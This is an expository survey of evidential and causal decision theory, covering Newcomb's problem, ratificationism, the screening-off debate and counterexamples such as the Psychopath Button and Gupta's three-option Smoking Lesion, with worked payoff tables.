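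Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, replies that an agent in the first stage controls only her present choice and should treat her later bet as she would another person's act. Two prisoners who each defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring this about alone. Spencer and Wells also distinguish a single choice among strategies from two separate choices, and side with causal theory about the separate choices. These replies give a causal theorist a reason to apply the rule to single choices only, so Ahmed goes too far in saying that this position has no motivation. But they do not show that the evidential theorist has chosen badly.

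Neal argues that Ahmed overlooks an instability in the case. He imagines a causal theorist who chooses a whole strategy at once and rules out the two dominated ones, leaving only the strategies that bet against the forecast. At first she thinks the predictor probably forecast one-boxing, so she inclines towards two boxes, which would then pay $175. As she settles on two boxes, she comes to think the predictor probably forecast two-boxing, in which case she would get −$25. (Neal writes $75 here, but his payoff table shows −$25.) She now prefers one box, which guarantees $75. But as she leans towards one box, she thinks a one-boxing forecast more likely, and she prefers two boxes again.

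Neal is right about causal expected value. If the agent is 20% confident that she will take one box, her probability of a one-boxing forecast is 32%, and taking two boxes and betting against the forecast is worth $39. If she is 80% confident, the probability is 68% and the same strategy is worth $111. The alternative is worth $75 in both cases, so her preference reverses. The evidential values don't change with her confidence. They are $15 for the first strategy and $75 for the alternative. Neal does not claim that evidential theory is unstable here.

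The evidential theorist does have an incentive to switch. Supposing she takes one box and bets right, her own strategy is worth $85, while taking two boxes and betting wrong is worth $135. The best reply to that second strategy is to take one box and bet against the forecast, and from then on the best replies alternate between the last two strategies. She chooses the first strategy in this chain and does not follow the chain any further.

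Neal's argument could trouble an evidential theorist indirectly, by casting doubt on the predictor's reliability. He imagines a display showing "1" or "2", a button that changes it, and a timer that makes the displayed choice final at a moment the agent cannot anticipate. A causal theorist keeps pressing the button, so her final choice may depend on a passing thought about dinner. Neal concludes that a predictor would have to simulate her thinking in detail to be even 80% reliable. The evidential values give an evidential theorist no reason to start wavering like this, but if she caught herself doing it, she might decide that the predictor was less than 75% reliable about her, and would then bet against the forecast.

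### Choosing an option that she expects another to beat

Just after deciding to stay, the man in Damascus is 99% sure that Death is coming there and believes that leaving would save his life. A critic will say that he now prefers to leave and that staying is irrational.

An evidential theorist can reply that the man would face the same criticism in Aleppo, so it gives him no reason to choose one city over the other. She can also deny that he prefers to leave in the sense that matters to her. If he left, he would take that as evidence that he will die in Aleppo. Newcomb's problem is harder for her, because two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not.

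Defenders of one-boxing often point out that one-boxers usually end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. He gives an example with successive choices in which evidential theorists predictably do worse. Spencer and Wells attribute the difference in wealth to the situations in which people choose. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains more than $1 million, and two-boxers in a room that contains $1,000, so even a bad choice in the first room pays more than a good choice in the second.

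An evidential theorist can accept this explanation. She values one-boxing because it is evidence that she is in the rich room. The causal theorist replies that her choice does not affect which room she is in. They agree about how much each group earns, so the earnings cannot settle which of them is right.

### Stable access to a guide

Spencer and Wells propose that a quantity can guide a choice only if the agent has stable access to it. She has stable access when she is in a position to know that a particular option has the highest value of that quantity, and would still be in a position to know this on the condition that she chooses it. Without stable access, she could not know both what she will choose and that her choice is best by that measure.

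Spencer and Wells illustrate the requirement with a problem called the Frustrater. An agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, which together contain $100. If a reliable predictor predicted that she would take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The causal expected values of the boxes always add to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and the envelope is never best. But once she supposes she will take the better box, the other looks better. She therefore has no stable access to causal expected value, and they hold that she should take the envelope. If the predictor is reliable enough, the envelope also has the highest evidential value.

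An agent who knows her own probabilities and utilities has stable access to V in any finite problem if her conditional probabilities stay fixed. She has to stop just short of being certain which option she will take, so that the others still have evidential values. Requiring stable access is therefore not in itself an objection to evidential theory.

The objection also needs a premise about actual value. Spencer and Wells define the actual value of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. They hold that she must maximise actual value whenever she has stable access to it. In Newcomb's problem, she does not know how much either option would pay, but she knows that two-boxing would pay $1,000 more, and she would still know this on the condition that she takes both boxes. They conclude that she must take both.

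They also report that Ahmed suggested replacing actual value with "e-actual value" in reply. This is the value that the agent would expect an option to have if she learned every fact that is evidentially independent of her choice. Her choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains, so those facts don't include its contents, and one-boxing can have the higher e-actual value. Spencer and Wells object that this gives the wrong result in the Frustrater. If box A in fact contains $100, they think the agent clearly ought, objectively, to take A, but the envelope has the highest e-actual value.

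An evidential theorist could say that taking A would be lucky, but deny that the agent ought to take it. She can still explain why someone who had looked inside would advise taking A, since its evidential value would also be 100 once the agent knew that it contained $100. But she has to deny that A was already what the agent ought to take before the agent learned what it contained.

### Whether options have objective values

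The same conflict arises in ethics. Schwarz, in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payoffs measure the moral value of the outcomes, and the agent wants only the morally best outcome. According to objective consequentialism, she ought to do whatever would lead to the best outcome, given all the facts, known and unknown. She knows that this is two-boxing, but an evidential theorist must call two-boxing irrational. Schwarz considers this unappealing, though not contradictory. He notes that the conflict disappears if she knows exactly what each option would bring about. For example, if she could see the million in the opaque box, two-boxing would also have the higher evidential value.

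Ahmed and Spencer, in *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* (2020), argue that evidential theory is incompatible with options having objective values. They reason that if options have such values, an agent who is certain that one option has the highest may always rationally choose it, which evidential theory sometimes forbids. They consider three arguments for the incompatibility and reject two, including one that relies on Newcomb's problem alone. They accept the argument that, for any objective value, there can be a problem with the structure of Newcomb's in which the agent is certain that one option has the highest objective value but another has a higher V.

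E-actual value seems to avoid this conflict. V(A) is an average of the e-actual values A might have, with the same weights for every option because the relevant facts are evidentially independent of the choice. So if the agent is certain that A has a higher e-actual value than B, V(A) is also higher than V(B). But e-actual value depends on the agent's own conditional probabilities, so it is doubtful that this value is objective.

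Ahmed and Spencer disagree about whether to reject objective values or evidential theory, with one inclined each way. An evidential theorist who rejects objective values can still say which option would be best for an agent with more information, since new information can change V, but she cannot say that one option is best given all the facts, regardless of what the agent knows.

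## The view that a rational choice must be ratifiable

Richard Jeffrey, who gave evidential theory its standard formula, came to think that the formula favours the wrong option in Newcomb's problem. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he added the requirement that a choice be ratifiable, which means that no other option looks better to the agent on the supposition that she has finally decided on this one. Sobel quotes the maxim as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." An agent who accepts this view, known as ratificationism, must choose an option at which a switching chain can stop.

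Versions of the view differ in strength. Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen*, takes Jeffrey to mean that ratifiability is both necessary and sufficient for a correct choice, which would permit either act in the Nice Demon. Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes a rule on which the agent first discards the unratifiable options, then takes the remaining option with the highest expected value. In the Nice Demon, she would take the second act.

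### Separating the decision from the act

Jeffrey applied this test without causal notions by separating an agent's final decision from her act. Let dA be the proposition that her final decision is to do A. His version of the conditional value is

U_A(B) = Σ_s P(s | dA and B) u(B, s)

where B is now something she does, possibly by accident, after deciding on A. A change of mind does not count as such an accident, since dA concerns the final decision. Sobel reports Jeffrey's examples: a brain haemorrhage may stop a prisoner from confessing after he has decided to, or a secret dose of sodium pentothal may make him confess after he has decided not to.

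Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts 99% of decisions correctly, and that slips, in which the agent doesn't do what she decided to do, are rare and independent of the forecast. Once the agent knows her decision, her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, because her decision screens off her act from the forecast.

Supposing that she has decided on one box, she is 99% sure that the million is there, and supposing that she has decided on two, she is 1% sure, regardless of how many boxes she then takes. The conditional values are therefore the same as before, and the chain goes from one box to two and stops, although plain evidential theory still favours one-boxing.

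Jeffrey's formula gives these values without sorting states into those the agent can influence and those she cannot. In the earlier calculation with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", two-boxing was worth only 11,000 on the supposition of one-boxing. Under Jeffrey's formula, if the agent has decided on one box but takes two, the predictor is 99% likely to be wrong about what she takes, in which case she gets $1,001,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000, as it was with the other states.

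### What a slip can reveal

Jeffrey's formula relies on slips, in which someone decides on one option but performs another. Someone who is certain that she will carry out her decisions therefore cannot use it. Anyone else has to consider what an improbable slip would be evidence of.

In Newcomb's problem Jeffrey needs the screening-off condition

P(s | dA and B) = P(s | dA)

for every A, B and s. Rabinowicz points out that an agent may regard her decision as a slightly less reliable sign than her act. Even a slight difference matters here. Suppose she has decided on one box. One-boxing is ratifiable if her probability for the million is at least 0.001 higher when she carries out the decision than when she slips and takes both boxes, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 that the second box would add.

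The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the case that troubled Jeffrey. Two prisoners who think alike must each confess or stay silent, and neither can influence the other. If both confess, each serves 4 years. If both stay silent, each serves 1. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 10. When a prisoner's decision screens off his act from the other's act, confessing is the only ratifiable option, because it shortens his sentence whatever the other does. In van Fraassen's version, however, anything that might make one prisoner depart from his decision is likely to affect the other in the same way.

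We can measure the strength of this link by q, the probability that the other prisoner slips if this one does. For simplicity, let the prisoner be certain that, when neither slips, the other man does the same as he does, and let his utility be minus the number of years he serves.

| Act under assessment | Having decided to confess | Having decided on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | −4q |
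| Stay silent | 9q − 10 | −1 |

Silence is ratifiable when q is at least 1/4, and confessing is ratifiable when q is at most 2/3. Between these values both are ratifiable, and the two-stage rule selects silence because it has the higher evidential value. The maxim can therefore lead to silence even when, if one prisoner slips, the other probably does not.

Plain evidential theorists will not mind this, since they favour silence anyway, but Jeffrey did, because he was sure that the prisoner should confess. According to Sobel, Jeffrey still endorsed ratificationism in a 1981 paper but had changed his mind by the time he finished the second edition. He writes in its preface that the maxim gives the right solution in many troublesome cases, "(alas! not all)". Rabinowicz adds that Jeffrey explicitly limited the maxim to cases in which screening off holds.

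Sobel finds van Fraassen's story implausible, because changes of mind do not count as slips and it is hard to see why a haemorrhage or a drug would affect both prisoners or neither. But he thinks the case refutes the maxim as a general rule as long as it is possible.

Other philosophers have asked whether a rational agent may believe in such a link at all. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) discusses this question in connection with Ellery Eells's related defence of evidential theory, which relies on the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. That defence needs something like "symmetric fallibility". Given either state, the agent must think she is as likely to decide on A and do B by mistake as to decide on B and do A by mistake. The two kinds of mistake then cancel out, so her act is exactly as good a sign of the state as her decision.

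Eells and Elliott Sober defend a similar condition by arguing that standards of rational choice apply less well to someone who thinks that outside forces will make her act match the outcome, however she deliberates. Armendt replies that an agent can violate the condition while being far less helpless than that. The prisoners' case supports his reply, because each may expect to slip only once in a million decisions, and so have almost complete control over what he does, even when q is as high as 0.9.

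Sobel's own counterexample needs no such coincidence. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes the word POPCORN, too briefly for him to notice, when and only when there is some left, and that he will go for popcorn only if the flashing influences him. If he supposes that he has decided to go, he is nearly sure that there is popcorn, and being kept in his seat by accident would not change that, so going still looks better. If he supposes that he has decided to stay, then finding himself on the way to the lobby would suggest that the signal had influenced him and that there is popcorn, so going again looks better. The chain moves from staying to going and stops there. Sobel thinks it is clear that the man should stay in his seat, because he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

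This difficulty would remain even if the screening-off condition were restored, because both options would then be ratifiable and the two-stage rule would select going, which has the higher evidential value. An evidential theorist may accept that answer, but ratificationists who agree with Sobel about the case need a different second stage.

### What survives of the doctrine

Skyrms keeps the simpler formula, which relies on causal judgment to pick out the states. He defends a claim ratificationists have made, that pursuing a ratifiable option cannot lead an agent to an option that is not worth choosing, but doubts another of their claims, which is roughly that causal and evidential theory must agree at the moment of action.

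His defence allows the probability of each state given each act to change during deliberation, as long as it changes continuously. Suppose that an agent ends up certain of doing A, and that A was ratifiable throughout some period leading up to that moment. Then A has the highest causal expected value when she acts. If B had a higher value at that moment, B would also be better on the supposition of A, because she is certain of A and so her probabilities for the states equal her probabilities given A. By continuity, B would already have been better on that supposition slightly earlier, which contradicts the assumption that A was ratifiable then.

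The theorem guarantees only that the choice will look best given the agent's beliefs when she makes it. This does not answer Sobel's objection, which concerns what the man in the cinema believed before he concluded from his own decision that there was popcorn.

Skyrms uses the Nice Demon problem to test the claim about agreement. The agent is certain that the demon's prediction is right, so the evidential values of the two acts are 1 and 2 as long as she gives both acts some probability. If she settles on the first act, the causal expected values end at 1 and 0, so the two theories rank the acts in opposite orders. If she settles on the second act, the causal values end at 0 and 2, so the theories agree on the order but not on the value of the first act. She cannot remove these differences by starting to doubt the demon. Because she began by giving zero probability to a wrong prediction,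 someone could get from her for nothing a bet that pays if the demon is wrong, then sell it back to her once she had begun to doubt.

Skyrms concludes that no coherent model of deliberation with continuous changes makes the theories agree from every starting point. He acknowledges that someone might defend the claim that they agree for special kinds of rational agent by ruling out this example's starting beliefs.

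He also shows how ratifiability can follow from self-knowledge. Suppose an agent is about to receive some information and will then take the option with the highest causal expected value. She already knows what she would choose after each possible message, including how she would break ties. Option A is best given each message that would lead her to choose it, so it is also best given that one of these messages arrives. One of them arrives exactly when she will choose A, so A is best on the supposition that she will choose it. A is therefore ratifiable, and she can know in advance that she will choose a ratifiable option. The information may be just what she learns by thinking.

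In Newcomb's problem such an agent is already certain that she will take both boxes. One-boxing has zero probability and therefore no evidential value, so the two theories no longer conflict. But this result gives a one-boxer no reason to change her mind, because it assumes that the agent maximises causal expected value. A one-boxer who knows herself equally well is certain that she will choose an unratifiable option.

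### Whether ratificationism is still evidential

The maxim departs from evidential theory more than Jeffrey's formula suggests. If decisions and acts are separate, an evidential theorist can evaluate the decisions themselves. Deciding to take one box is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, while deciding to take both is evidence that it is empty. A ratificationist ignores this comparison and compares acts while supposing that she has made a particular decision. She needs a reason for doing so, and the obvious one is that her decision does not affect what is in the box.

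In Newcomb's problem, screening off makes the agent's probability for the million the same whichever act she performs. A causal theorist would hold that probability fixed anyway. When some correlation remains between act and state, as in van Fraassen's case, a causal theorist still ignores it because the act does not affect the state. An evidential theorist who avoids causal notions has no comparable reason to call the correlation misleading.

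Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, obtains the structure of Jeffrey's test more directly from beliefs about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. He finds that Jeffrey's kind of decision theory and causal theory coincide under certain restrictions on the agent's beliefs. This is one way to make ratifiability precise, but it is little help to someone who hoped to avoid causal or counterfactual notions.

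Joyce reports that Jeffrey gave up ratificationism as a solution to Newcomb problems because of strong criticism of the screening-off assumption. Joyce does not find Jeffrey's worries compelling, but he argues that the valid ratificationist arguments tacitly presuppose causal decision theory. If he is right, an evidential theorist cannot use these arguments to justify two-boxing on her own terms, and a causal theorist can accept them but does not need them to justify it.

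Jeffrey then tried another approach. In his later chapter *Decision*, he questions whether Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. Let A be the act of taking one box and M the presence of the million. The rules of probability give

P(A) / P(not A) = [P(A | M) × P(M | not A)] / [P(not A | M) × P(M | A)]

so someone who fixes all the conditional probabilities on the right also fixes how likely the agent is to take one box. If the forecast is 99% reliable given either choice, and if 99% of agents for whom the million is present take one box, the agent must be exactly 50% confident that she will take one. Jeffrey objects that this leaves no room for deliberation, during which the probabilities of her acts should be free to change.

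But Newcomb's problem requires fixing only the probability of the million given each choice. If those probabilities stay the same while the agent becomes more confident that she will one-box, the probability of one-boxing given the million can rise too. Joyce also rejects Jeffrey's conclusion and holds that a deliberating agent is free to believe what she wants about her own acts.

### Whether a choice that fails the test must be wrong

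Ratificationism has had more success among causal theorists. Harper proposes that an agent first narrow her options to the ratifiable ones, if there are any, and then choose one with the highest unconditional causal expected value. The second stage gives Sobel's answer in the cinema case when both options are ratifiable. Harper's reason for the first stage is that committing to an unratifiable option gives an agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

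An example by Eells and Harper, which Armendt discusses, shows how widely the rules' recommendations can differ. In it, a reliable predictor forecasts only whether the agent will choose C.

| Option | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Assuming the predictor is certain to be right, the agent's best option is A if she supposes that she will choose C, and B if she supposes that she will choose A. The chain stops at B, so a ratificationist chooses B, with an evidential value of 3. Under plain evidential theory, the agent chooses C, with a value of 4. Under causal theory, she chooses A if she is more than 50% confident that the predictor forecast C, B if she is less than a third confident of this, and C if her confidence is in between.

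Armendt thinks that an agent who is, say, 60% confident that the forecast is C should choose A, which is then worth 3.4 to her, against 3.2 for C and 2.4 for B. If she notices where her deliberation is leading and changes her beliefs, she should use the new beliefs, but she needs no extra test. He counts a choice as ratifiable if she would remain happy with it, and such a choice can still be wrong. An evidential theorist has a different reason to resist the ratifiability test, which makes her give up an option worth 4 for one worth 3.

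Rabinowicz makes a similar point against Jeffrey, using the example of two travellers, X and Y, who hope to meet. Each must go left, right or straight on. They meet only if both go straight on or if one goes left and the other right. The left road is pleasant, the right road is hard, and the straight road has a heavy toll. The travellers think alike, and in the past they have nearly always chosen the same direction, usually left. X's utilities are as follows.

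| X's direction | Y goes left | Y goes straight | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Straight | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose X is 90% confident that Y will go whichever way X decides to go, and that, given X's decision, his act is no further evidence about what Y will do. If X supposes that he has decided to go left, going right looks best, and vice versa. If he supposes that he has decided to go straight, going straight is worth 0.4 and neither alternative is worth more than 0.2. Going straight is therefore his only ratifiable option. Yet if, before deciding, he is 60% confident that Y will go left, going right has a causal expected value of 0.6, while going straight is worth at most −0.1.

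Here the ratifiable option has the highest evidential value, whereas in the Shell Game it has the lowest. An evidential theorist who adds the ratifiability test to her theory therefore cannot assume either that it will favour options with high evidential value or that it will count against them.

Rabinowicz at first concluded that an option's stability gives an agent some reason to choose it, though not a decisive one. In *Ratifiability and stability* (Rabinowicz, 1988), he instead argues that such considerations provide no reason for or against an option.

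### Chains that do not stop

If every chain cycles or continues forever, no option meets Jeffrey's requirement, so a strict ratificationist has nothing to recommend. Rabinowicz reports Jeffrey's guess that this happens only to irrational agents, whose beliefs or preferences must be somehow pathological, and finds it baffling. The man in Damascus wants to live and trusts good evidence about Death's appointment book, and neither seems pathological.

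Harper answers by letting the man choose a mixed option. Suppose that meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping is worth 0, that the cities are equally attractive, and that Death foresees the mixture but not which city the chance device will select. If an even mixture is available and we treat Death's predictions as certain to be right, the conditional values are as follows.

| Option under assessment | Supposing he stays | Supposing the mixture | Supposing he flees |
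|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −100 | −50 | 0 |
| Even mixture | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Flee | 0 | −50 | −100 |

The mixture is ratifiable, since nothing in its column is higher than −50. It is only weakly ratifiable because staying and fleeing do equally well in that column. A chain of best replies that begins in either city still alternates between the two cities and never reaches the mixture. A chain that allows smaller improvements can move from a city to the mixture and stop there.

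Plain evidential theory supports the mixture more firmly. The mixture has an evidential value of −50, compared with −100 for each city, so an evidential theorist strictly prefers it without applying a ratifiability test.

Harper also considers a man who gains 5 units from being in Damascus, whatever Death does. He again recommends an even mixture, because it guarantees an expected utility of −47.5 wherever Death goes. Whether this mixture is ratifiable depends on what adopting it indicates about where Death will go. If it makes the man think Death is equally likely to go to either city, the mixture is not ratifiable, because staying in Damascus has a higher expected utility of −45. The two cities are equally good only if he is 52.5% confident that Death will go to Damascus. If Death's probabilities match the man's, the ratifiable mixture is therefore one that selects Damascus with probability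 0.525.

In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) finds it strange that rationality should require one particular mixture when the agent who adopts it regards other options as equally good. He shows that the puzzle can arise without an opponent who predicts her choice. In his example, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, which also makes them reckless enough to smoke in this situation. Smoking is therefore evidence that smoking is dangerous for the person, while abstaining suggests it would have been safe. If the probability that a person has the gene rises continuously with the chance of smoking she adopts, some intermediate chance is weakly ratifiable.

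An evidential theorist may prefer a different mixture even when a ratifiable one exists. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 without the gene and −9 with it, that abstaining is worth 0, and that a person who gives herself a chance x of smoking has probability x of having the gene. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10x, so the ratifiable chance is 0.1, at which smoking and abstaining are both worth 0. The evidential value of the mixture is x(1 − 10x), which is highest when x is 0.05. At that chance smoking is worth 0.5 while abstaining is still worth 0, so she has an incentive to smoke outright.

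Gibbard is unsure what is rational in the smoking case and wonders whether anything is. Someone with greater powers of reasoning could work out from the agent's dispositions whether she has the gene, and choose accordingly. The agent cannot do this for herself, because however rational she is, she would need to be more rational than that.

He suggests a solution for games between two players. Rationality may permit several options, including either pure act, and a player may not know which the other will choose. Each player's uncertainty about the other can then make the options equally good, even though neither uses a chance device. If this is right, a mixture can be one of several rational choices without being required.

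Chance devices may also be unavailable, or using them may carry a penalty. Skyrms notes that the penalty might be large enough to make any pure act preferable, or that the demon might foresee the result. Rabinowicz stipulates that his travellers face harsh punishment for tossing a coin or have a religion that forbids it. Even a small penalty makes a weakly ratifiable mixture unratifiable. If using the device lowers the payoff of the man in Damascus by any positive amount c, the mixture is worth −50 − c on the supposition that he adopts it, while each city is still worth −50. He then has an incentive to switch to a city, and no option is ratifiable. The mixture still has a higher evidential value than either city if c is below 50, so a plain evidential theorist would choose it.

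Harper calls cases without any ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and accepts that his theory recommends nothing in them. This is hard to accept in the case of the man in Damascus, because a fee of one unit does not make his beliefs or preferences any less reasonable, yet it would turn a problem that Harper's rule can solve into one where a ratificationist has no advice. In the endless row of numbered boxes, even free mixtures do not help, because none of them is ratifiable when the predictor can foresee only the mixture. Skyrms suggests that an agent who foresees that no decision will be ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current causal expected value, despite the regret she expects.

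## Evidential rules for choosing when no option is ratifiable

A ratificationist who wants to advise the man in Damascus can treat ratifiability as a priority instead of a strict requirement. This view, called lexical ratificationism, ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, and ranks the options within each group by evidential value. The name refers to dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only when their first letters are the same.

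A therefore ranks above B if only A is ratifiable, or if both or neither are ratifiable and V(A) is greater than V(B). The rule agrees with the two-stage rule that Joyce describes when at least one option is ratifiable. It agrees with plain evidential theory when none is, so the man in Khan's version should stay in Damascus.

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, argues that causal and evidential decision theory each recommend irrational acts. He considers lexical ratificationism as a replacement for both, but rejects it because of a case with three options.

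### The Psychopath Button

Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan thinks it is clearly irrational for Paul to press it.

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood gives pressing a utility of −90 if Paul is a psychopath and 10 if he is not, and refraining a utility of 0. The conditional values are as follows if pressing would make Paul certain that he is a psychopath and refraining would make him certain that he is not:

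| Option under assessment | Supposing he presses | Supposing he refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Each option's arrow points to the other, so neither is ratifiable. Strict ratificationism therefore recommends neither to Paul, although Wedgwood agrees with Egan that refraining is rational. Lexical ratificationism recommends refraining, because its evidential value is 0 and that of pressing is −90.

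Under causal theory, whether Paul should press depends on what he expects to do. His probability of being a psychopath equals his probability x of pressing, so pressing has a causal expected value of 10 − 100x, which is positive only when x is below 0.1. Under causal theory, then, he should press only while he is more than 90% confident that he will not press. Egan regards even this as a refutation of the theory. Joyce (2012) disagrees, and treats Egan's problems as lopsided versions of Death in Damascus.

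In this example, the lexical rule and plain evidential theory always agree, so the ratifiability test makes no difference to the recommendation. Let q be the probability that Paul is a psychopath given that he presses, and suppose q is higher than the probability that he is one given that he refrains. If q is above 0.1, the lexical rule recommends refraining, either because refraining is ratifiable or because neither option is and refraining has the higher evidential value. If q is below 0.1, the rule recommends pressing, which is the only ratifiable option and also has the higher evidential value.

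### The Smoking Lesion

The test does make a difference in Egan's Smoking Lesion case. Susan would enjoy smoking. She knows that smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because one condition tends to cause both. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to her, cancer is worth −100, and her probability of cancer is 0.3 given that she smokes and 0.05 given that she doesn't.

| Option under assessment | Supposing she smokes | Supposing she abstains |
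|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −29 | −4 |
| Abstain | −30 | −5 |

Both arrows point to smoking, as both arrows in Newcomb's problem point to two-boxing. The lexical rule recommends smoking, as Egan does, while plain evidential theory recommends abstaining because −5 is higher than −29. The lexical rule therefore agrees with Egan in both cases.

An evidential theorist may question whether Susan's choice is evidence about her health. The blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) points out that examples of this kind assume an agent with imperfect access to her own mind. If the condition leads people to smoke by giving them a certain desire, and Susan can tell whether she has that desire, her choice may give her no further evidence about the condition. Smoking would then also have the higher evidential value, by 1.

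Someone who favours two-boxing may also doubt that Egan's cases call for a new theory. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem and similar cases do not refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases do not refute it either.

### Gupta's counterexample

The Three-Option Smoking Lesion, a case supplied by the philosopher Anil Gupta, led Egan to reject the lexical rule. Paul may smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or abstain. Because of how various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would tend to be better off with cigarettes and cigarette smokers with cigars, but both groups would tend to be worse off if they abstained. People who abstain tend to be best off abstaining.

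The following numbers fit this description, where h is any positive number.

| Option under assessment | Supposing cigars | Supposing cigarettes | Supposing he abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigars | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Cigarettes | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Abstain | −20 | −20 | h |

The arrows from cigars and cigarettes point to each other, and the arrow from abstaining leads back to abstaining. Abstaining is the only ratifiable option, so the lexical rule recommends it, however small h is. Egan objects that if Paul is inclined to smoke, abstaining is the only option he can be sure is wrong. Egan concludes that Gupta's cases "refute every form of ratificationism".

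The Shell Game has the same pattern of arrows, and Schwarz credits Skyrms with making this kind of objection to ratificationism in 1984. In the Shell Game, however, the ratifiable option clearly pays least. In describing the smoking case, Egan compares what each group would get from the three options, but does not say whether abstainers end up better or worse off than smokers.

If h is 2, smoking has the higher evidential value, by 5 to 2, and an evidential theorist will agree with Egan. If h is 8, plain evidential theory also recommends abstaining, so an evidential theorist has no reason to treat the case as a counterexample to the lexical rule.

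A causal theorist will usually, but not always, side with Egan. Suppose Paul considers cigars and cigarettes equally likely. If h is 2, abstaining has the highest causal expected value only when he is more than about 93% confident that he will abstain. If h is 8, the threshold is about 77%.

*Problems for Decision Theories* defends the lexical rule. If an initial inclination towards cigars were evidence of the associated lesion, Paul could notice the inclination and switch to cigarettes. The case therefore works only if the evidence is his final decision. In that case, if the rule persuades him to abstain, his decision is strong evidence that abstaining is best for him.

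According to the post, Egan replied that a theory of rational choice should also tell us when to criticise other people's decisions. A man who has chosen cigars probably has a lesion that would make abstaining harmful to him, so it would be bizarre to tell him he should have abstained. The post concludes that in such cases we cannot advise anyone else until we see what they decide.

This defence shows that someone who follows the rule will be content with his choice, but the same is true of any ratifiable option. In the Shell Game, someone who picks the shell with 10 cents under it is also right to think that the other shells are empty. Egan's reply is inconclusive too. If we judge the cigar smoker by the lesion he probably has, we should tell him that he ought to have smoked cigarettes, and we should tell a cigarette smoker that he ought to have smoked cigars. By this standard, the abstainer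 is the only one we can't criticise.

### Letting cycles compete with ratifiable options

Johan Gustafsson denies that Gupta's case defeats every form of ratificationism. In his doctoral thesis, *Preference and Choice* (2011), he proposes a new version that he says gives the right answers in the Smoking Lesion, the Psychopath Button and the Three-Option Smoking Lesion.

A ratificationist might do this, for example, with a simple rule that is not Gustafsson's own formulation. The agent draws one arrow from each option to a best reply, using a fixed rule for ties. She then removes every option that no arrow points to, along with the arrow that leaves it, and repeats this until no more options can be removed. Finally, she chooses the remaining option with the highest evidential value.

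In the Smoking Lesion, no arrow points to abstaining, so Susan removes it and smokes. In the Psychopath Button, each option has an arrow pointing to it, so both remain, and Paul refrains because refraining has the higher evidential value. In Gupta's case, all three options remain, and the rule recommends smoking if h is below 5 and abstaining if h is above 5. It therefore gives Egan's answer for only some of the numbers that fit his description.

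With n options, the procedure removes options in at most n − 1 rounds. Each remaining option's arrow points to an option that survives the next round, so at least one option always remains. When the procedure ends, every remaining option has at least one arrow pointing to it. There are as many arrows as remaining options, so exactly one arrow points to each, and following the arrows from any of these options leads back to it. The procedure therefore leaves exactly the ratifiable options and the members of cycles, and removes the options that a chain visits only once.

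With infinitely many options, the procedure may never finish. In the endless row of numbered boxes, the predictor puts 1 in the predicted box and 2 in the next. No arrow points to box 1, so the first round removes it. The second round removes box 2, and so on. Every box is eventually removed, but there is no last round. The lexical rule does better here, as it permits any box. None is ratifiable, and each has an evidential value of 1.

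If the row is endless in both directions, every box has an arrow pointing to it, and the procedure removes nothing. The agent may then take any box, including box 7, which she could not take when the row began at box 1. But a chain that starts at box 7 is the same in both rows, and boxes she would never reach from there do not seem relevant to whether she may choose it.

### Neuteboom's two-order rule

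Neuteboom (2014) also tries to rescue ratificationism from Gupta's case, in *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?*, a paper in the *Erasmus Student Journal of Philosophy*. She presents her proposal as a version of causal theory. She calls an option first-order ratifiable if it passes the usual test. Option A is second-order ratifiable if no first-order ratifiable alternative B has a higher value, supposing B is chosen, than A has, supposing A is chosen. The agent should choose the option with the highest evidential value among those ratifiable in either sense, or among all the options if none is ratifiable.

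As stated, this rule agrees with plain evidential theory whenever some option has the highest evidential value. An option's evidential value is its value on the supposition that the agent chooses it. No alternative has a higher evidential value than the best option, so the best option is always second-order ratifiable, and the rule selects it. Under this rule, Susan should therefore abstain and an agent in Newcomb's problem should take only one box, which few causal theorists would accept.

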